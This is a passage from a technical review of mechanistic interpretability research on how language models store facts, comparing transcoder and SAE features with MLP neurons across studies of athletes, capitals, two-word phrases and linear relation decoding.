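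The XOR network itself can partly illustrate his point. Take a one-step copy with four features, one for each input that makes the expression true:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3).$$

For inputs anywhere between −1 and 1, at most one of these is active, and their sum is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b| + |c-d| - 3).$$

The original two-step network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b|-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(|c-d|-1) - 1\bigr).$$

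If both differences are at least 1, the two formulas are the same. If either difference is below 1, both formulas give 0, because the other difference can't exceed 2. The copy's final answer is correct for every input in this range, including fractions absent from the training data. Outside the range, the reader's test would distinguish this copy from the original. On the input $(2, -1, 1, 1)$, for example, the original gives 1 and the copy gives 0. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained may have different weights, so it could fail on other inputs.

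Either formula predicts the network's answers to inputs between −1 and 1, but the two aren't interchangeable when the goal is to change the network, as it is when editing a stored fact. Setting $e$ to zero changes the answer in the original, and the one-step formula has no $e$.

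## Testing transcoder features against the model's own neurons

Another way to judge a transcoder is to look for its features in the weights of the MLP layer it copies. The layer applies its nonlinearity only inside its neurons, so a transcoder feature that closely matches one neuron describes a step the layer takes. A feature that matches no neuron may describe something several neurons do together, or something only the transcoder does.

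### Knowledge neurons

The idea that single neurons hold facts predates transcoders. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) used an attribution method to find neurons that express particular facts in fill-in-the-blank sentences. Suppressing or amplifying a fact's neurons changed how strongly the model expressed that fact, and the neurons tended to be active on prompts that expressed it. The paper also included two preliminary case studies that used the neurons to try to update or erase facts. It covered only single-word answers and left open how the neurons interact.

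*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later questioned the link between such neurons and knowledge. One difficulty is that a neuron can affect the model's answer to a factual question without storing the fact. Suppose a neuron raises the score of every capital city. Suppressing it makes "Austin" less likely as the answer for Texas and "Paris" less likely for France, but the neuron doesn't link either place to its capital. The baseball neuron in Pythia is similarly ambiguous because it partly amplifies a sport that earlier layers have already identified.

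### Neurons as an alternative to learned features

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries largely because they considered single neurons uninterpretable. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) checked how much the dictionaries improved on neurons. They applied SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to the MLP neurons of five models. In one version, they kept only the ten most active neurons at each token.

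The neurons scored in a similar range to the SAE features on all eight measures. One test measures how well a few units can detect a property such as the sentiment of a text. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scored 0.846, the transcoder 0.854 and the full set of neurons 0.827. Keeping only ten neurons lowered the score to 0.768. But a network with random weights scored 0.798, so a good result on this test doesn't show that a feature is part of anything the model has learned.

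SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which tests whether editing features can change one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan is in, without changing others, such as its capital. For the same layer, the SAE's edits left the other attributes unchanged 98.5% of the time but changed the intended attribute only 0.2% of the time. An edit that does nothing would also leave the other attributes unchanged, so this result provides almost no evidence about how the model separates one fact from another.

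Ye and colleagues then compared transcoder features with neurons and found that most of the features had no similar neuron in the MLP. They suggest that the transcoder may be creating new features instead of representing what the layer does.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested neurons as the units of circuits. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector. Those entries are arbitrary coordinates, while each entry of the hidden layer passes through the nonlinearity separately. Switching to the hidden layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better attribution method that holds attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts fixed, much as an attribution graph does.

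Their main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have" rather than "has". About 200 hidden neurons reproduced nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb when the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation. Circuits built from SAE features were no sparser. But subject-verb agreement follows a rule, so this result alone is weak evidence about how the model looks up facts.

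#### The capital of Texas in neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets from a city to its state to the state's capital, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers. That is about 0.06% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, although a different threshold would give a different count.

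The researchers chose 23 of the 257, all with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

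The researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by scaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group to between zero and twice its normal value. They regard this neuron as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. But the same neuron matters for many states, so it can't be what links Texas to Austin. It acts more like the invented neuron that promotes all capitals.

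The "Dallas" group is more relevant to how a model recognises an entity. It has two neurons, and neither is specific to Dallas. According to their automatic descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron that responds to many Texan places could take the model from a city to its state without a unit for that city, much as the basketball feature in the four-athlete example worked without a unit for Michael Jordan.

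This is good evidence that a neuron circuit for a fact can be small and partly readable. It doesn't contradict the Pythia study, which tried to explain how about 50,000 neurons stored 1,500 athletes' sports. The Dallas circuit covers one prompt, and more than 90% of its neurons are outside the six groups. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

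### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

If neurons and transcoders can produce similar circuits, some transcoder features may be the same as neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They first had to define what it means for a feature to match a neuron. These models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

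$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x.$$

When $g_i$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl[(u_i + g_i)^2 - (u_i - g_i)^2\bigr].$$

Strong positive activations therefore come from inputs along $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$, and strong negative ones from inputs along $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They use these combinations as the encoder directions and the neuron's output vector, with the matching sign, as the decoder direction.

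A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the measurement. These thresholds allow angles of more than 45 degrees, but a random vector of this dimension would rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1 to even the closest of 20,000 candidates. In most of the transcoders, features whose encoder and decoder are both close to a neuron also form a visibly separate cluster.

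Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model, and 37% and 83% in the largest. The percentage of active features that are neuron features also depends strongly on depth. The table gives this percentage for each half of several models.

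| Model | Early half | Late half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (narrower dictionary) | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |

Only the last two of the 13 don't show the rise from early to late layers. The contrast between layers is stronger in attribution graphs for ordinary text. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the ten most influential features per token in Gemma 3 12B, neuron features made up 13% of those in the first third of the layers and 75% in the last third. They suggest that early neurons may respond to more unrelated things, which would make them less useful as targets for a sparse feature. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' estimate that superposition is greatest in the first quarter of a model's MLP layers.

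In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. This narrower range can make the feature easier to interpret. When a language model had to judge which of two units a piece of text belonged to, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features if the examples came from each unit's strongest activations. It did noticeably worse with neurons if the examples came from the whole range of activations.

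### The features that match no neuron

Most features in a typical dictionary don't match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski used three tests to see whether these features correspond to anything stable in the model.

#### Agreement between training runs

If a feature describes something in the MLP, a transcoder retrained from a different random start should find it again. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Each transcoder kept only the 64 most active features at each token, and the two runs in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

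| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 (20%) | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times wider slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. Even the largest dictionary had only about as many recurring features as the layer has neuron units (20,480, counting each sign separately). Widening the dictionary therefore mostly adds features that another run would not reproduce.

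The result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU transcoders of 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at most a fifth of the recurring features can be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the rest. This exception matters for the Michael Jordan graph because the CLT used to produce it was also a JumpReLU model.

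A feature can be accurate even if it appears in only one run. When the two dictionaries in the four-athlete example have equal loss, one run could learn the players and another the sports, and both would describe real regularities in the layer's outputs. But a Michael Jordan feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the MLP treats him as a unit.

#### Drift from the starting weights

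A transcoder's features start as random vectors, and training rotates them. In the TopK transcoders, neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their starting encoders. Other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting encoders, and many were above 0.8. Unrelated vectors in a space of this size would have a similarity of about 0.02, so many encoders kept a large part of their random starting vectors.

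This overlaps with the test of agreement between runs. Suppose both runs learn exactly the same direction for a feature, but each encoder keeps a cosine similarity of $c$ to its own starting vector. If the starting vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the learned direction, the two trained encoders have a cosine similarity of

$$1 - c^2.$$

At the median $c$ of 0.48, this is 0.77, which still counts as a match. When $c$ is above about 0.55, the result falls below 0.7, so the features fail to match even though both runs learned the same thing. Some of the disagreement between runs could therefore come from incomplete training. In a JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most features that were ever active moved far from their starting point, whether or not they matched a neuron.

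Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. The training objective evidently allows many different encoder directions. This weakens the case for neuron features somewhat, because a feature can stay close to a neuron just because it started there. In the standard transcoders, however, features started in random directions and moved towards neurons, which is better evidence that training found them in the layer.

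#### The slopes of the layer

Comparing Jacobians tests whether two layers respond the same way to small changes in their input. Each active transcoder feature adds one term to the transcoder's Jacobian, the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors. This let the researchers calculate the Jacobian separately for neuron features and for all other features. They then measured the cosine similarity of each to the MLP's Jacobian, treating each matrix as a single vector.

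In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar pattern at all layers of this model. Most features that match no neuron therefore help to reproduce the layer's outputs without reproducing its slopes. In late layers, keeping as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active features gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

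A score of 0.05 is small but probably not pure chance, since two unstructured random matrices of this size would typically score about 0.0004. A correct feature can also have a low score if the model spreads it over many neurons. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 neurons respond to Michael Jordan, and each also serves 100 other names that the rest don't. Write $e$ for Jordan's name direction and $d$ for the direction of his facts. Neuron $i$ has input weights $e + n_i$ and output weights $d + w_i$, where $n_i$ and $w_i$ hold the names and facts of the other 100 people. If all these directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the cosine similarity between the correct feature's term, $d e^{\top}$, and the Jacobian of these neurons is

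$$\frac{1000}{\sqrt{1000^2 + 2 \times 1000 \times 100 + 1000 \times 100^2}} \approx 0.30.$$

When the input is Jordan's name, the layer's output along $d$ is about three times as large as the combined stray output, so the layer recalls his facts reasonably well. A feature that reads $e$ and writes $d$ describes this accurately. But the feature's encoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to each neuron, so it isn't a neuron feature, and it scores far below 1 on slopes. Spreading the same feature over 10,000 neurons, each also used for 1,000 other names, would lower the score to about 0.1. Olah anticipated this problem when he proposed comparing Jacobians.

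These features could therefore score low because they are artefacts of training, or because they are real features in heavy superposition. The Jacobian alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

#### Two cases with partial matches

A case from Gemma 3 4B supports the second explanation, that features share neurons. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder has features that respond only to "red". A combination of four neurons approximates the decoder of one such feature with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence as preliminary.

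Another test removed transcoder features and measured the effect on addition. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. In one open transcoder, 87 features write to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely match the neurons' output directions, and 24 match less closely. Removing the 63 lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider them artefacts. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 may carry some of the same information as the 63 and matter only when those are gone.

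### Two-word phrases

The test closest to name lookup used 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". Recognising such a phrase is the same kind of problem as recognising "Michael Jordan", because neither word is enough on its own. Colour words and addition don't require a model to join two tokens into one name.

For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,600 examples with the full phrase, 800 with only the first word, and 800 with only the second. If the phrase were "Michael Jordan", the negative examples would include names like "Michael Phelps" and "Alexis Jordan". They then searched layers 0 to 5 for the single unit that best separated the full phrase from the negative examples.

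Both neurons and transcoder features could do this fairly well. Across the six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron's average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89, and the best transcoder feature's was between 0.96 and 0.99. With eight neurons instead of one, the average AUC rose to about 0.98 or 0.99. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that groups of neurons represent compound words.

A unit can have a high AUC without representing the phrase. For example, a neuron could respond more strongly to "social security" than to either word alone, but even more strongly to something unrelated. The researchers therefore checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit.

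| Model and units | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder trained at several dictionary sizes at once | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the routed experts | 20.1% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder usually had a feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, while the neurons had none. This is the difference between the sparse and distributed accounts of names, measured on 1,500 examples instead of one. It is also good evidence that a transcoder can have readable features for inputs that have no readable neurons.

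The two Qwen transcoders imitate the same model and separate the phrases about equally well, but one has roughly eight times as many features that pass the stricter check. The researchers attribute this gap more to the training method than to feature quality. Such a large difference between transcoders would be surprising if the phrase features came straight from the MLP.

The phrases are also common, occurring at least 3,000 times in a sample of a billion tokens. Under similar conditions, Olah's toy transcoder learned a dedicated feature that the original layer lacked. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original model represents the phrase features.

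The last row of the table shows that a model can have phrase units of its own. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small expert networks and routes each token to a few of them. Each layer has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. For about a fifth of the phrases, the chosen neuron's strongest example contained the phrase. In the expert that processes every token, the rate was 0.9%. The result is preliminary and comes from one such model, but it fits the earlier argument that the number of neurons limits how many entities can have their own unit.

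### What follows for name features

In Pythia 2.8B, the lookup of an athlete's sport happens mainly in MLP layers 2 to 6 of 32. In most of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, neuron features are rarest in the early layers. This suggests that readable name features in early layers are among the least likely to match the model's own neurons, though nobody has tested this directly. The layer-1 feature for "Michael Jordan" in the attribution graph may be one without a match, but no published comparison tests this.

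The graph came from a CLT, and the evidence on CLTs points in the same direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each feature's total squared decoder length goes to later layers in two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. This share correlated negatively with the similarity between the feature's encoder and the closest neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 in every layer they reported. In late layers, a separate group of features close to a neuron sent about half of their output to later layers, while features far from any neuron typically sent more than 80%.

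They take this as a preliminary sign that connections across layers don't follow the original model's computation. An early name feature that writes a sport to several later layers would be among the doubtful features. But a correct CLT could produce the same correlation. If the model builds up a fact over five layers with different neurons in each, a single feature that represents the whole process need not match one neuron in the first layer. The measurement can't distinguish such a feature from one that skips a step.

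The comparison with neurons also assumes that neurons are the right standard. They are in the small sparse model built by Korznikov and colleagues, but an ordinary MLP has no limit on how many neurons can be active at once. If early layers recognise names with large groups of shared neurons, most features in a correct description would match no neuron. This sharing would give early layers few neuron features and also make them the layers that most need a dictionary.

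Neurons are also hard to match in copies trained without a sparsity penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary MLP to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using the same width and formula. It left only 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained, but about 27% of the original neurons had no close match in it. In a copy a quarter as wide, several loosely related neurons together reproduced the effects of some original neurons that had no match. A missing match is therefore weaker evidence of a false mechanism than it might seem.

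Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobians layer by layer, but they tested agreement between training runs only at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and drift from the starting weights only at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Layer 22 is well after the layers where name lookup would be expected in both models. It is therefore unknown whether early name features recur across training runs, or whether training moves them far from their random start. A direct test would be to train several transcoders on the early layers, search each for features of the same few hundred athletes, and check whether the groups of neurons behind those features also agree across transcoders. Removing one such group from the original model should then erase that athlete's sport and leave most others intact.

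## Which kinds of facts get readable features

Comparing athlete features across several transcoders would work best for the most famous athletes, because a dictionary has limited room and training fills it with features for whatever occurs often. Fame is probably not the only property that matters. Others could include whether the name is one token or several, whether many entities share the attribute or each has its own, and whether the attribute can be guessed from the name.

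### How often the entity appears

The clearest evidence on frequency comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and many other famous people. To look for missing features, they ran prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. The model wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether it specifically named the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

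The researchers then took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the training data. Common words nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive features}},$$

where a feature is alive if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

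| Dictionary size | Alive features | Approximate frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | once in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

Suppose a famous athlete appears once in a million tokens and an obscure one once in a billion. The famous athlete appears about 12 times as often as the threshold for the largest dictionary, so he probably has a feature there. The obscure athlete is about 80 times too rare and would need a dictionary with roughly a billion alive features. With a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, each feature has 4,096 encoder weights and as many decoder weights, so that dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights, more than a thousand times as many as a 7-billion-parameter model. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the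 obscure athlete would also require a thousand times as much training text as the famous one.

The threshold makes sense if training puts features where they reduce the loss most often, so that $N$ features cover roughly the $N$ most common concepts. By Zipf's law, the $n$th most common item in many collections has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, so the rarest covered concept would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues mention this connection only as speculation.

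The rule is a limited guide to names because it comes from single words with few other meanings, whereas most athletes' names have two or more tokens. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's own, so when a feature is missing, the experiment can't show whether Sonnet never learned to represent the concept or only the SAE missed it. Several features together may also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An obscure player might likewise appear as a combination of features for his sport, country and decade.

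The result also concerns what a vector represents, not how an MLP layer computes it. A transcoder has limited width and a similar sparsity penalty, so a similar threshold is plausible, but this is an inference. Olah's toy model showed that repetition can also give a transcoder a feature that the original layer lacks, so fame makes a readable feature more likely but also less reliable as evidence of how the layer works.

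### Names of one token and names of several

The name of a country such as France is usually a single token, so the MLP layers can start from a vector that already represents the entity. For "Michael Jordan", they must first combine two tokens. Transcoder features were readable for common two-word phrases like this one, but neurons were not.

This step can fail for less famous names. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) built a tool called the entity lens for the open model OLMo-3-7B. For the prompt "[name] is known for", they calculated how changes in the vector at the end of a name affect the model's output. They averaged these effects over other entities of the same type and used the average to list the words that a given name's vector promotes most.

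For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top entry was "whistlebl". The likely source is Thommessen, a law firm known for work on digital whistleblowing. The top five entries for the actor Barry Sobel included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the last few tokens of a name tend to determine which entity the model represents.

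They inferred this from the word lists and didn't examine the units that recognise the names. But we would expect this pattern if the model has no AND of first name and surname for an obscure person and falls back on the surname. A feature active on "Barry Sobel" could then have a clear label but represent someone else with the same surname.

### Attributes that many entities share

A feature for "in Texas" can apply to every city in the state, while a feature for one company's chief executive applies only to that company. We might expect shared attributes to be easier to find in a model than attributes unique to one entity. No study discussed so far compares transcoder features across many kinds of facts, but researchers have compared how easily a simple map can recover different attributes from an entity's vector.

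Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J. Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of an entity's name in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. For each relation, they used the approximation

$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

The matrix $W$ is the average Jacobian from $s$ to $o$ over eight example entities, and $b$ is a constant for the relation. The factor $\beta$ corrects for the fact that $W$ alone underestimates how much the output changes. The map succeeds on a new entity if the map's top word matches the model's prediction.

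The map succeeded more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. It matched about 85% of GPT-J's predictions for countries' capitals, 80% for athletes' sports and 44% for people's occupations. For companies' chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name dozens of them correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

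Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The table shows ten of these relations, with the average number of entities that share each answer.

| Relation | Entities per answer | Success of the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark → continent | 189 | 92% |
| Athlete → sport | 64 | 95% |
| Person → occupation | 27 | 71% |
| Star → constellation | 12 | 47% |
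| Company → headquarters | 4 | 54% |
| President → birth year | 1.3 | 74% |
| Country → currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| Country → capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Person → father | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company → chief executive | 1.0 | 5% |

How widely entities share an attribute's values only weakly predicts success. The rank correlation across all 28 relations was 0.36, which could be due to chance. Capitals and fathers are both rarely shared, yet they are at opposite ends of the success scale. Sharing also makes the test easier, because a map can do well with little information about the landmark when there are only five possible continents.

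How strongly the model associates the entity with the answer predicted the map's success better. The entity lens is not given the relation, but its ranking of the model's answer correlated at 0.74 with the map's success. When the model wrote freely about each entity, it mentioned the capital for 29% of countries but the father for only 11% of people. In six other models, the correlation was between about 0.4 and 0.7.

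Frequency also matters, although how often an entity appears may not be enough on its own. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links linear representations to how often the entity and the answer occur together in the training text. In the newer data from Rohweder and colleagues, this co-occurrence correlated with success at 0.46, compared with 0.14 for the entity's own frequency. Individual countries showed a similar pattern. OLMo correctly named the capitals of 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The linear map reproduced 7 of the 9 from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 the researchers added, which are rarer in text.

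Some scores overstate the agreement between the map and the model because the test checks only the first token of an answer. Birth years first scored 100%, but only because both the model and the map were predicting a space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the first token of a year such as 1743 was "174", so the 74% in the table, which comes from only 19 presidents, measures agreement on the decade at best. For people's universities, the model's predicted token was "University" in 54 of 91 cases.

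#### Reading an attribute out and computing it

The linear map covers only the later part of recall, after earlier layers have added information to the entity's vector. When Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the raw embedding of the name, it performed much worse. The attribute must therefore become readable mainly through processing in the earlier layers.

In Pythia 2.8B, a linear probe could read an athlete's sport even though the researchers couldn't explain how the MLP layers had computed it. A score of 95% for sports is therefore compatible with both the sparse and the distributed accounts. The 5% for chief executives doesn't rule out readable features either, since the model might have a clear feature for a company and use several nonlinear steps to get from that feature to the executive's name.

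The maps capture something the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues inverted them to calculate how to change an entity's vector so that the model would give a different answer, such as guitar instead of trumpet for Miles Davis's instrument. These edits worked about 94% of the time for capitals, 90% for sports and 57% for occupations.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each term of the map contributes. For the same 22 countries, the full map for capitals gave 12 correct answers, and its constant $b$ alone gave none. When they replaced the term $\beta W s$ with the matching term from the map for *largest cities*, the map still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant seems to select the kind of answer, while the other term supplies the country. This resembles the additive recall in the Michael Jordan graph.

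### Clues in the name

When a name is correlated with the answer, a model can use a general rule instead of storing each entity separately. The dataset includes relations from a personal name to a likely religion and birthplace, and the linear map matched OLMo's predictions 97% of the time for both. Hernandez and colleagues classify these relations as biases because the answer is a stereotype about the name rather than a fact about a particular person.

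A feature for names from one region would be useful for many people, including people the model has never encountered, so it is more likely to be readable than a feature for an arbitrary list of players. Dunefsky and colleagues found one such feature in GPT-2 small, which responded to the endings of Eastern European surnames.

A clue helps only if the model interprets it correctly. The star name "rho01 Cnc" contains "Cnc", the standard abbreviation for its constellation, Cancer. But the words its vector promoted most included "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", which relate to computer-controlled machine tools.

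### Weights that few inputs use

Facts can also be distinguished by whether the weights behind them are useful for many inputs or only a few. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025) measured this with curvature, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction.

Averaging over many texts separates the two cases. Suppose one weight direction matters for 1% of texts and has a curvature of 1 on each of them, while another matters for one text in a million and has a curvature of 10 on that text. Their average curvatures are

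$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.000001 \times 10 = 0.00001.$$

The direction that the model uses for only one text is ten times as sharp on that text but a thousand times as flat on average. Removing the flattest directions should therefore mostly remove weights that the model uses for few inputs.

Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into components that each read one input direction and write one output direction. They estimated each component's curvature by multiplying the average strength of the inputs along the direction it reads by the average sensitivity of the loss to the direction it writes. In MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest from the input matrices. They then compared the edited model's performance with the original's.

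| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Recalled facts fall between reasoning and recitation. The edited model's loss is specific to recall, because it could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the source.

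The results also differed by relation. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model on companies' chief executives. Linear maps also do worst on that relation, which suggests that some facts rely on structure that many inputs share, while others depend more on weights that few inputs use. The researchers ranked the relations by frequency only roughly, using data from a different model.

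This result is limited evidence about sparse features for two reasons. First, a weight direction that many inputs use needn't have a meaning a person could state, so a fact can survive the edit without having a readable feature. Second, the edit affected late layers, whereas Pythia looks up an athlete's sport much earlier, so Merullo and colleagues may have damaged the steps that extract or write out the answer and left the lookup largely intact.

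### Separate facts with a common geometry

Facts that a model memorises one at a time can still end up in an organised form. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways to store pairs of entities. In an associative memory, entities have unrelated vectors and a separate matrix records which entities are paired, as in the constructed fact-storing layers. In a geometric memory, the positions of the entities' vectors reflect the whole network of pairs.

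As an invented example, suppose a model memorises only that Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen go with the Chicago Bulls, and that Babe Ruth and Lou Gehrig go with the New York Yankees. A geometric memory could use these two-dimensional vectors:

- Jordan and Pippen: (0.59, 0)
- Bulls: (0.84, 0)
- Ruth and Gehrig: (0, 0.59)
- Yankees: (0, 0.84)

These values come from writing the pairs as a matrix of ones and zeros and keeping only its strongest pattern for each team. The score for a pair is the dot product of its two vectors.

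| Pair | Memorised | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Bulls | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Jordan and Pippen | no | 0 | 0.35 |
| Jordan and Ruth | no | 0 | 0 |

The geometric memory links Jordan with his teammate even though no training example paired them, and each of its axes has a readable meaning. But it is less precise, because memorised and inferred pairs get similar scores.

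Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for this using graphs in which many separate paths spread out from one central node. They trained transformers from scratch to memorise every connection and to write out the full path to some of the end nodes. The models could then produce paths to end nodes that had been left out of the path training. With associative memory, this would require chaining many lookups without any training on the intermediate steps, which should be extremely hard to learn. The geometry also appeared when the models were trained only on the individual connections. Neither a shortage of capacity nor pressure towards a shorter description explains why the models learn this geometry rather than plain lookup.

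This weakens part of Google DeepMind's argument that a memorised table has no useful intermediate structure. If a player's vector already reflects his team, a later layer can read a property that many players share. But the structure has to come from connections between the facts. If every player had his own team, the facts would be isolated pairs, and the vectors would have nothing further to encode. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for reasoning over memorised facts is limited to symbolic tasks. A geometric arrangement of entities also doesn't show which neurons or features produce it.

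### Random strings

A canary string is a unique random string that developers plant in documents so they can later check whether a model trained on those documents. Language models can often reproduce these strings, so they must store them somehow. In an online discussion of the athlete study, one reader expected a wide enough SAE to find a feature for Michael Jordan but didn't see how an SAE could help with a canary string, which has no internal structure.

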